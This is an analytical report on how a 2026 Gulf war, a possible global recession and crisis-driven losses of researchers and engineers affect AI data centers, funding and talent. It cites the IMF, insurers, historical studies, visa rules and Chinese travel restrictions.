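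Such a design works well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least two are down together is about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets all three, because the failures then have the same cause.

The outages hit banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, but they stayed local. Earlier AWS software faults had spread around the world. The repairs took far longer than anyone first suggested:

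- On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day.
- On April 30, it warned of several more months of disruption and said billing was still suspended (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026)).
- In September, it said that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three UAE zones (Dalatey (2026), in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*).

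Customers who had stored data only in the AWS data centers hit by Iranian strikes lost it. Most other affected customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment, and Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital expenditure in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

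Iran also attacked Oracle data centers in the region. Epoch AI classed the AWS and Oracle sites as non-AI facilities, so the strikes probably removed very little frontier compute. An AI developer would have had more trouble moving than a bank did, because AWS had room for the bank's software elsewhere, but few companies have thousands of spare accelerators.

### Stargate UAE

Iran's most valuable AI target, Stargate UAE, was still under construction. It is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt data center for OpenAI and the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming it as a potential target, with a map purporting to show its location.

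By September the UAE was redesigning the project, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase was going ahead with added protection against air attack. The rest would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country, some of them underground. Planners were also adding drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported good progress.

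Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. If they added 10% to the cost of the first phase, that would be another $3 billion. So Epoch AI was right to see a serious risk to Gulf data centers, although it was writing after the first strikes. It also warned of cancellations, but the largest project has not been cancelled. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, which would limit the effect of a delay there.

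### Insurance against war

Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners buy separate war cover. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports prices from Joe Peiser of Aon, a large insurance broker. Before the war, $100 million of cover in the region cost $250,000 a year, or 0.25% of the sum insured. By April 2 it cost $5 million, or 5%.

Insuring the whole first phase of Stargate UAE would cost $75 million a year at the old rate and $1.5 billion at the new one. The new premium would add nearly 18% to the $8.5 billion a year that a site of that size costs in the United States. Epoch AI thought an increase of 10% to 20% could stop some data center projects.

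But no owner could have bought that much cover. The most that Aon could arrange for a single data center fell from $3 billion before the war to about $100 million by April, or from a tenth of a $30 billion project to about a three-hundredth. A private developer whose lenders insist on insurance might then have to stop building. The UAE can continue because the state is rich and willing to carry the risk itself.

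Those prices are from the fifth week of the war and may have changed a lot since. Insurers had reason to stay cautious because they had about $50 billion of war policies in the Middle East at the old, lower premiums. Peiser expected their losses to exceed the estimated $750 million from four years of war in Ukraine.

### Gulf money

Epoch AI thought Gulf investment was the channel most at risk. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, largely from oil and gas. Gulf investments in AI had reportedly totaled $300 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the company could easily find $100 billion or more in the region.

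The war cut into the income behind those funds. About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through Hormuz. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still exporting more than 5 million a day through pipelines that bypass the strait, but by mid-September attackers had hit a Saudi pipeline (Ghobari and Abdallah (2026), in *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves*).

The hardest part of the forecast to grade is whether the funds have cut their AI commitments. By March 12, both the UAE and Saudi Arabia had said they did not plan to change their investment strategies, but the war was less than two weeks old. A fund can also keep its existing commitments while making fewer new ones, and that effect might take a year or more to show. The UAE has a particular reason to keep paying, because it agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips.

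Even a complete stop in Gulf investment in AI would not have ended the boom. Epoch AI put that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year. A figure of $50 billion would be about 5% of the capital expenditure analysts expected from nine large cloud companies in 2026. The loss would fall mostly on companies that rely on outside investors, such as OpenAI.

### What would carry over to a larger war

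The Gulf war did not reach the chip factories. TSMC and SK Hynix lost a supplier of gas and helium, but they kept their ports, power and staff, and ships could still bring replacements from elsewhere. In a blockade of Taiwan, the United States would have plenty of gas and helium to sell but might be unable to deliver them. Epoch AI's argument about margins would then apply only to the supplies that got through. The good record of Asia's factories in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare in a war over Taiwan.

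The length of the closure is more relevant, and more worrying. Iran restricted the strait for about 35 weeks up to early November, with short breaks, even though the United States was bombing Iran for part of that time. The CSIS war games of a Taiwan blockade covered only 20 weeks. China has far stronger forces than Iran, so planners should probably not assume that a blockade of Taiwan would be short.

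Governments would probably also hoard again. China banned helium exports during a war it was not fighting in, and in a war of its own it could ban exports of the minerals it refines. Japan and South Korea host American forces, as the Gulf states do, so insurers might pull back from them just as quickly.

Amazon could plan to replace its wrecked servers because factories in Taiwan were still making chips. If a war closed those factories and also damaged data centers, owners could not replace their destroyed accelerators for months or years.

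## What would a global recession do to the money behind AI?

In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that the Gulf war could bring the world close to a recession. That hasn't happened, and AI spending is part of the reason. But AI spending now supports the economy that funds it, so a recession could start in the AI industry as well as spread to it.

### The IMF's forecasts

The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 if the war was short. In its severe scenario, with more damage to energy infrastructure and tighter credit, growth fell to about 2% in both 2026 and 2027, and inflation rose to about 6%. World population grows by a little under 1% a year, so output per person would still rise by about 1% a year.

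The war lasted much longer than the main forecast assumed, yet in October the IMF expected global growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) attributes a slight improvement in the outlook largely to AI investment. Energy markets also adapted better than feared, as importers found other suppliers, drew down stocks and used less fuel. The IMF estimates that growth would have been 2.5% without those adjustments, according to ThaiPublica's *IMF Says World Economy Is Strong but Near Its Limits* (2026).

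The IMF's main October forecast depends on oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resuming by March 2027. It also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

A sharp slowdown would hit some countries much harder than others. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's first-quarter forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). Only 32 countries now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

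### The IMF's scenario for an AI bust

In one scenario in the October report, AI disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to Phoenix's *IMF Works Through Three Endings for the AI Boom* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The IMF adds that an out-of-control AI system or a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack could also destroy confidence. It does not say how likely any of this is.

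In April the IMF expected growth to settle at about 3.2% in the medium term. Subtracting 1.3 points leaves 1.9%, which is about as bad as the severe war scenario but not a global recession. The severe war scenario took about 1.2 points off growth in 2027. Subtracting both shocks from 3.2% leaves 0.7%, so output per person would fall, and the two together could cause a global recession. Adding them is crude, because a halt in data center construction would reduce demand for energy and so soften the combined effect, while frightened lenders could make it worse than the sum.

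The IMF's estimates of the damage from an AI correction have grown. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) reports that the October 2025 scenario, which assumed only a moderate fall in AI shares and somewhat tighter credit, lowered world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The newer estimate is higher partly because its scenario is harsher, but also because the boom is much larger.

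Older comparisons with the dot-com bubble are out of date. In BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said an AI crash should do limited damage because AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for dot-com investment between 1995 and 2000. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh now estimates that American spending on data centers and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of output a year through 2032. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since his measures total spending and Gourinchas's measures an increase, but few people would now call the boom small by historical standards.

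### Where the money comes from

AI developers and data center owners draw on at least five kinds of funding. The amounts in the table are examples rather than totals, and they overlap because OpenAI can spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips. The delays are rough judgments based on how each kind of funding works.

| Source of money | Example from 2026 | What a recession does first | Likely delay |
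|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own income | Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter | Advertisers and cloud customers spend less | One to four quarters |
| Bonds and private credit | Amazon's property and equipment spending exceeded that income by $34.9 billion | Lenders charge more or refuse new loans | Days to weeks |
| Vendor financing | Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI | Suppliers earn less and have less to invest | Two to four quarters |
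| Venture capital and other private investment | OpenAI announced a $110 billion round | Investors delay new rounds or offer less | Weeks to months |
| Public share sales | Anthropic raised about $81 billion | Companies postpone listings | Days |

### Profits and debt

Online advertisers can cut their budgets within weeks, but cloud customers often have to wait for their contracts to expire, so a hyperscaler's cloud income falls more slowly than its advertising income. The company lowers its spending plan once the loss shows up in its quarterly results. Because it has usually ordered chips months ahead and has half-finished buildings to complete, deliveries might not drop until two to four quarters after its income does.

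For a hyperscaler, losing access to credit could matter more than losing income. Suppose a recession had cut Amazon's third-quarter operating cash flow by a fifth, to $33.9 billion. If Amazon could still have raised the other $34.9 billion it needed from elsewhere, it would have had to cut capital expenditure by only 11%. If it could have spent only its operating cash flow, the cut would have been 56%. However, Amazon also has cash in reserve, and some of the spending goes on warehouses. Phoenix quotes a Moody's executive as saying that the hyperscalers entered this investment cycle with plenty of cash.

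Rich companies may choose to cut spending anyway. Google's annual reports show that its capital expenditure fell from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, even though its revenue grew and its profit rose by about half. Capital expenditure then rose to $4 billion in 2010. Google was in no danger, but a supplier that depended on its orders would have lost two-thirds of them for a year. Today's hyperscalers might cut less because each fears falling behind in AI, though that fear would weaken if they all cut together.

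Debt markets react faster than customers do. A company that has already sold a 10-year bond at a fixed rate owes the same interest in a recession, but if it needs a new loan, investors can demand a much higher rate within days. Weaker borrowers may be unable to borrow at all for a while.

Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies using money from insurers and pension funds, are somewhat steadier because their investors usually commit money for years. But the funds can still refuse new deals. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion joint venture to build a data center in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80%, and Meta rents the site on a lease that first comes up for renewal after four years. A recession would not stop the rent payments, but it might prevent Meta from financing another site the same way, and it would make lenders worry about whether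 Meta would renew.

Smaller data center companies could fail without losing any customers if they had to refinance their debt at higher interest rates. Suppose a company owes $10 billion at 9% interest and earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs. It can pay its $900 million in annual interest. If it has to refinance the whole debt at 14%, its annual interest rises to $1.4 billion and it defaults. In October, worries about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits pushed down the price of bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, even though the world economy was still growing.

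The chips are poor security for a long loan because they lose value as newer chips come out. In January the IMF warned that frequent upgrades would squeeze profits and require much more borrowing.

Interest rates would help in some recessions and hurt in others. In an ordinary slump, inflation falls and central banks cut rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for financially sound companies. In a recession caused by war and expensive energy, inflation might be 6%, and central banks might have to keep rates high while AI companies' customers were cutting back. A war over Taiwan would probably cause the second kind of recession, and AI companies would also be unable to get some chips at any price because nobody could deliver them.

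### Suppliers who finance their customers

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer or invests in it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which sell it computing power. Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of its share. The remaining $30 billion of the round came from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

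This arrangement supports sales in good years, but if a customer fails in a bad one, the supplier loses both the customer's future orders and the money it put into that customer. If the supplier then stops financing other customers, they order less too.

Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, is the standard warning about lending to customers. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, many of them young phone companies that were building networks before they had enough paying users. When investors stopped funding those companies, several went bankrupt, including Winstar, a large customer, in April 2001. Lucent's revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $8.5 billion in 2003.

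Nvidia is much stronger than Lucent was. It has very high profit margins, and its $30 billion stake in OpenAI is worth less than a year of its profits, so it would easily survive losing the whole stake. But it would probably be less willing to make another such investment when OpenAI would find it hardest to raise the money elsewhere.

### Venture capital and share sales

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies. Their own investors have already committed most of the money, so the funds can keep supporting a few favorites through a downturn, but they become far pickier about new investments. Howell, Lerner, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found in *How Resilient Is Venture-Backed Innovation?* that early-stage deals in the United States dropped by 38% in the two months after the pandemic arrived, while later-stage deals barely changed. In four decades of data, they found that early-stage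 funding also weakened during other recessions.

A longer bust also affects later-stage investment. American venture investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Very large AI funding rounds depend less on ordinary venture funds than on SoftBank, Gulf investors and a few technology companies. Because there are so few of these investors, losing one could leave a funding gap of tens of billions of dollars.

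Stock markets can close to new companies even faster. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts 380 initial public offerings in the United States in 2000 and only 80 in 2001. Offerings fell again from about 160 in 2007 to 21 in 2008. A listing takes months to prepare, but its price depends on investors' mood in a single week. Phoenix reports that two Australian data center companies suspended their listings in October 2026 because markets were too volatile.

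Anthropic raised money while the market was open to new listings. On November 19, 2026, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest listing on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price.

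Those swings matter if Anthropic wants to sell more shares, pay for an acquisition in stock or keep employees whose pay depends on the share price, but they don't affect the cash it has already raised. If all $81 billion went to the company, the money would cover decades of losses at Anthropic's recent rate, but only six quarters at OpenAI's. Anthropic's losses could easily rise toward OpenAI's rate if it built more data centers of its own or its revenue stopped growing, so the listing would delay a cash shortage but not rule one out.

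OpenAI is less able to withstand a bad year because its spending plans depend on revenue catching up with its costs. Fortune published *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) in early December. Revenue can still rise when its growth rate stagnates, as it does at a company that grows by 50% every year.

If OpenAI's 2027 revenue came in $15 billion below plan and long contracts for computing power kept it from cutting costs, its cash burn for the year would rise from the expected $40 billion to $55 billion. At that rate, a funding round as large as February's would last two years. If OpenAI had to raise the extra money during a recession, investors would probably demand a lower valuation, and some might not commit until they saw who else would invest.

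### How earlier downturns affected research

The dot-com bust did the most damage to young companies that depended on outside investors. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) followed 1,347 listed American high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004 and estimated how their research spending responded to changes in cash flow and share sales. Young companies responded strongly to both, but mature ones hardly at all. The effect was large enough for the supply of finance to explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. However, cash flow and share prices also reflect how promising a company's research is, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to finance alone.

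Evidence from 2008 shows the same divide between companies that could borrow and those that could not. *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints* (Campello, Graham and Harvey, 2010) reports a survey of 1,050 chief financial officers in the United States, Europe and Asia at the height of the crisis. American companies that reported trouble getting credit planned to cut technology spending by about 22% the following year, far more than other companies did. At those companies, 86% of finance chiefs said they had to limit investment in attractive projects. The survey recorded plans and opinions rather than audited spending, but it is unusually direct evidence that good projects lose funding too.

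*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion et al., 2012) tested whether companies do more research in slow periods. In theory they should, because research takes people and equipment away from production, and there is less production to lose in a slump. The study covered about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004 and used records of missed payments to suppliers to identify those short of credit. When sales were weak, companies with good access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research, while those short of credit devoted a smaller share. In the industries most dependent on outside finance, the research share of companies short of credit fell sharply in bad years and did not recover by as much in good ones.

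The result gives some support to the idea that recessions favor strong developers, but it concerns research's share of investment, which can rise while research spending falls. If a recession leads a company to cut its total investment from $100 million to $70 million and its research spending from $20 million to $17.5 million, research's share rises from 20% to 25%. The distinction matters even more in AI, because much of the cost of research is computing power, and a developer can't protect its experiments while cutting its chip budget in half.

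The Great Depression is the most hopeful precedent. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014), Nanda and Nicholas compared the patents of companies that had research laboratories with bank failures in the surrounding counties. Companies in counties with more bank distress produced fewer and less influential patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. But total innovation held up fairly well because many research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

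Industrial research expanded even during the Great Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that the title describes the 1930s. American manufacturers employed about 6,300 research staff in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940.

Frontier AI lacks both protections that Nanda and Nicholas found. It needs enormous capital, and its developers all draw on the same few investors and global bond markets, so they have no equivalent of moving to a county with sound banks. A frightened investor in New York can affect data centers in Texas and Malaysia on the same day. The 1930s suggest that a depression need not stop technological progress in general, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the most expensive technology of its time would keep its funding.

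### Could a strong developer come out ahead?

Cheaper chips are the best argument that a recession could help AI developers, but a developer would get more chips only if prices fell by a larger percentage than its budget. Nvidia's margins are wide enough for it to cut prices a lot and still make money. A developer with a $4 billion budget could buy 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, or about 143,000 with a 30% discount. If the recession also cut its budget by 40%, it could buy only about 86,000 at the discounted price.

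The discount might not appear in a war over Taiwan, because the supply of chips would fall faster than demand. And TSMC could respond to an ordinary recession by building fewer factories, which would keep chips scarce in the recovery.

Electricity would probably get cheaper in a recession that started with banks or AI, because factories would use less. In an energy crisis it would get more expensive. But power is a small part of a large data center's cost, so even halving the price of electricity would save less than 4%. A company might benefit more from access to grid connections and half-built sites that others had abandoned.

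Phone companies laid far more optical fiber during the dot-com boom than anyone needed, and Steven Levy's *In the Plex* (2011) describes how Google bought unused fiber cheaply after the bust. Unlike fiber, which lasts for decades, AI chips age in a few years, so a buyer in a recession has to use them quickly, when demand may still be weak.

Investors can also buy before prices stop falling. Exodus, which ran data centers for internet companies, went bankrupt in September 2001. The British company Cable & Wireless bought most of its business for more than $500 million, but the American unit it formed went bankrupt two years later. Savvis bought that unit's assets in 2004 for $155 million.

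A takeover moves chips from a weak company to a strong one without adding to the world's total. It could still help the buyer a lot against its rivals, and layoffs elsewhere would make engineers easier to hire. So a recession could plausibly widen the lead of one or two American developers while slowing the industry as a whole.

### Which companies would survive

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and TSMC would almost certainly survive a global recession, because they could cover their costs from their earnings. Anthropic has a large financial cushion as long as its losses stay small.

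OpenAI's survival would depend more on its backers. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft own stakes in it and sell to it, so they would have good reasons to prevent a sudden collapse. They could invest more money on harsher terms, take over some of its data centers or buy parts of the business. A government might also step in. After such a rescue, OpenAI could be much smaller, and its investors rather than its managers could decide how much to spend on research.

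Companies that rent out chips and have a lot of debt would be the most likely to fail, along with young AI developers that needed to raise money within the next year. The timing of fundraising can matter a lot. Amazon sold €690 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, weeks before internet shares began to crash, so it had cash when many online shops ran out.

Chips would usually stay in use after their owners went bankrupt. Even if a recession cut the rent for an H100 by 80%, to $3,000 a year, the rent would still be about three times the cost of the chip's power. A creditor who seized the data center would earn more by running it than by switching it off, unless staff and buildings cost more than about $2,000 per chip a year. Bankruptcies would therefore remove little existing compute. The recession would instead slow the growth of compute, because the surviving companies would order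 fewer new chips.

### State money in China

China's government can order lending to rise when private investors pull back. In 2009, as credit shrank in the United States and Europe, Chinese banks made 9.6 trillion yuan of new loans, nearly twice as much as the year before. The national chip fund could likewise keep paying for factories during a recession that would force a private foundry to stop building.

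Steadier money doesn't always reach the best companies. In *Credit Allocation under Economic Stimulus*, Cong, Gao, Ponticelli and colleagues (2019) matched loans from China's 19 largest banks to manufacturers' financial data and found that, during the 2009–2010 stimulus, a disproportionate share of new credit went to state-owned companies and to those that got less output from their capital. In another recession, state-backed chipmakers such as SMIC might do well while private developers such as DeepSeek struggled to raise money. Alibaba, like the American hyperscalers, could fall back on income from its older businesses.

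State support also has limits. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company partly owned by a state university, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and had to restructure, although its main memory-chip factory kept running. Beijing let investors take losses while preserving the production it cared about, and it might do the same for AI.

A recession's effect on the balance between the United States and China is uncertain. A recession that started on Wall Street would probably slow American chip orders more than Chinese ones. But shortages of advanced tools and memory limit Chinese chipmaking more than a lack of money does, so China could keep spending through the slump and still get few extra chips.

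## Can AI developers and chipmakers keep their people in a crisis?

A company that keeps its funding and its chips through a crisis can still lose its staff. AI researchers who move abroad can be useful again within weeks, whereas chip engineers depend on particular machines and on colleagues who know the rest of the process. An AI developer's main worry is therefore that researchers will leave, while a chipmaker could be in trouble after losing only the few people who understand a crucial machine.

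### Where they work and where they trained

The United States employs more top AI researchers than any other country, though China educates the most. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 47% had a first degree from China and 18% from the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Among those at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States.

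China now relies less on foreign training for its AI researchers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers and found that 111 had studied and worked only in China. But Chinese researchers who settled in America have tended to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

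Chip engineers are much less international. TSMC had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024, most of them in Taiwan, and it recruits heavily from local universities. According to *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Taiwan*, a report from Japan's science agency, JST, foreigners make up 7% to 9% of Taiwan's workforce, but only about 6% of them are specialists, or about one worker in 200. Taiwan therefore has few foreign engineers who might go home in a crisis, but it also has little experience bringing them in. Taiwan News reports that Lin Pen-chien, a TSMC veteran who runs a university chip program, has warned that too few students stay for a doctorate, which leaves a shortage of future teachers as well as researchers.

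### Military call-up

Several years ago, Taiwan's defense ministry planned to call up about 260,000 reservists in its first response to an invasion, according to Chung's *MND says 450,000-strong force is ready*. Taiwan has roughly 3 million men aged 20 to 39, so if all the reservists came evenly from that group, a call-up of that size would take about 9% of it.

A chip factory could probably run with 9% fewer people, but losing one particular skill might stop it. Suppose it has 100 types of machine and the army takes 9% of its experts at random. With one expert per type, the factory should expect to lose its only expert on nine of them. With two per type, the chance that at least one type has no expert left is still 56%. With three, it is about 7%. A real call-up would be less random and could take several teammates who had served together.

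Israel's tech industry is the closest recent example. Israel called up about 360,000 reservists after the attack of October 7, 2023, and industry groups estimated that they included around 15% of the country's tech workers. Intel's chip factory in Kiryat Gat kept running. The Israel Innovation Authority later counted about 8,300 tech workers, or roughly 2% of the tech workforce, who left the country for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. So a technology industry can survive a large call-up, at least if reservists rotate home and the country can still trade. In a blockade, Taiwan might not be able to rotate its reservists home or keep trading.

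### Flight

Russia lost more developers after it invaded Ukraine. Wachs (2023), in *Digital traces of brain drain*, checked the locations that active software developers listed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1% of those who had been in Russia in early 2021 listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar nearby countries not directly involved in the war. Another 13.2% had hidden their location. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed, so the percentage understates the loss.

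Russia tried to keep its tech workers by offering them deferment from conscription and cheap mortgages in March 2022, and in September it exempted many of them from mobilization. In December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 had left during the year, but that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. He had reason to play down the damage, though remote work must have reduced it. An AI developer could also let its staff work from abroad if it trusted its security enough, but a chip factory needs people on site to repair the machines.

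### American visas and suspicion of foreigners

The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, which an employer requests for a particular person. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers from abroad in September 2025, but the government isn't currently collecting it. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, covers the court cases up to late November 2026. One federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025, and another struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. Trump extended it for a year in September 2026, but a third judge blocked it within two weeks.

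A proposed replacement fee could affect AI developers more than the original. The original fee exempted foreign students already in the United States, and AI companies recruit many of them. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the new fee of $103,265 would apply to every petition that counts toward the annual limit. Spread over a three-year visa, it would equal about 3% of the pay of a researcher who earns $1 million a year and about 34% of the pay of an engineer who earns $100,000. OpenAI would probably pay it, but a small chip company might not. AIP expects legal challenges to this fee too.

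In an emergency, delay would be a bigger problem than cost. Employers enter the H-1B lottery in March for jobs that start in October, so an engineer who fled a war in June might wait 16 months and might not win a place. An H-1B worker who is laid off generally has only 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, so a recession could send foreign researchers home just when rivals abroad were looking for staff.

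War with China would also put pressure on researchers born there. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists for undisclosed Chinese ties. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The Carnegie figures show that far fewer leave, but those figures come from peacetime. If a war drove out a quarter of the top researchers with Chinese first degrees, American institutions would lose nearly 10% of all their top researchers.

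Governments can also withdraw people from another country's factories. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a license. Within days, American suppliers of chipmaking equipment pulled staff out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC.

### Chinese travel limits

Some AI founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country rather than their seniority or employer, according to a Bloomberg report that ThePrint carried in May as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). By late September, the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval (Jung, *China Tightens Control of Key AI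 and Chip Talent*, 2026), which makes it harder to emigrate as a family.

A Chinese regulation that took effect on September 15 allows government departments to ban people from leaving the country. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the ban can apply to Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans, although other bans in the same article last six months to three years. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

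Song and Guan, two lawyers who analyzed the regulation, conclude that a person's job or employer cannot justify a ban without a violation. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define the offenses vaguely (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). As of November 6, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the new power. China also restricts companies from sending technical staff abroad under investment rules that took effect in July (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

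China's travel limits probably keep some senior people in the country, and in a war officials could extend them to thousands more without a new system. But they also give young engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) cites Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who argues that incentives retain people better than restrictions do. The limits also threaten a source of recruits that American developers would find very hard to replace.

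### What displaced scientists did for and to their countries

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side, and an Allied boycott of German science prolonged the separation until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on it from home. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated research, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

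A new war would harm AI research more through the loss of conversations, joint projects and hiring than through the loss of papers. Unlike the printed journals that earlier wars stopped, AI papers would still cross borders, and the leading American labs already keep many of their best methods secret. China might suffer more, since its developers still have more to learn from American ones than the reverse, but both sides would repeat work the other had already done.

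*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) measured how chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States affected invention there. It compared American patents from 1920 to 1970 in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. This was mostly because the émigrés drew new people into those fields, rather than because they made established inventors more productive, so much of the benefit took years to arrive. A country that admits AI researchers during a war could gain a lot from them, but it shouldn't count on them to make up for its own losses in the same year.

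Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of dismissing scientists from German universities with the effects of bombing the universities' buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing but not, even decades later, from the dismissals. This is the best evidence that people can be harder to replace than equipment. The difference is probably smaller for frontier AI, because rebuilding a data center requires advanced chips, whereas a German university could rebuild a laboratory with ordinary materials.

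### Plans to move Taiwanese engineers

In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers if China invaded. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, denied it, and the defense minister said the military's war games had not included such an evacuation, according to Taiwan News. Chung's *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers* reports that Chen also argued China could not make chips with a captured TSMC, because the company depends on a full ecosystem. This is also an argument against evacuation, since engineers who left would lose that ecosystem.

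Neither government has announced a plan since. The most detailed public proposal, *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists* (Richards, 2025), calls for Washington and Taipei to agree on voluntary resettlement before a crisis. American agencies would identify the essential engineers and prepare visas and housing, and allied countries would set up research campuses. TSMC's site in Arizona could take some of the engineers.

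Richards compares this with Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German specialists to the United States after the Second World War. But Germany had already lost the war, while Taiwan would still need its engineers to keep the factories open and might need some as soldiers. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, and Taiwan could easily do the same.

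The plan would also depend on very early warning. Moving 5,000 engineers with three relatives each would take about 67 flights of 300 people. Airlines could manage that in a few days before a blockade, but the departures might cause panic, and a false alarm would disrupt chip production needlessly. After a blockade began, it would probably be too late. The plan is more useful for rebuilding the industry after a war than for protecting supply during one.

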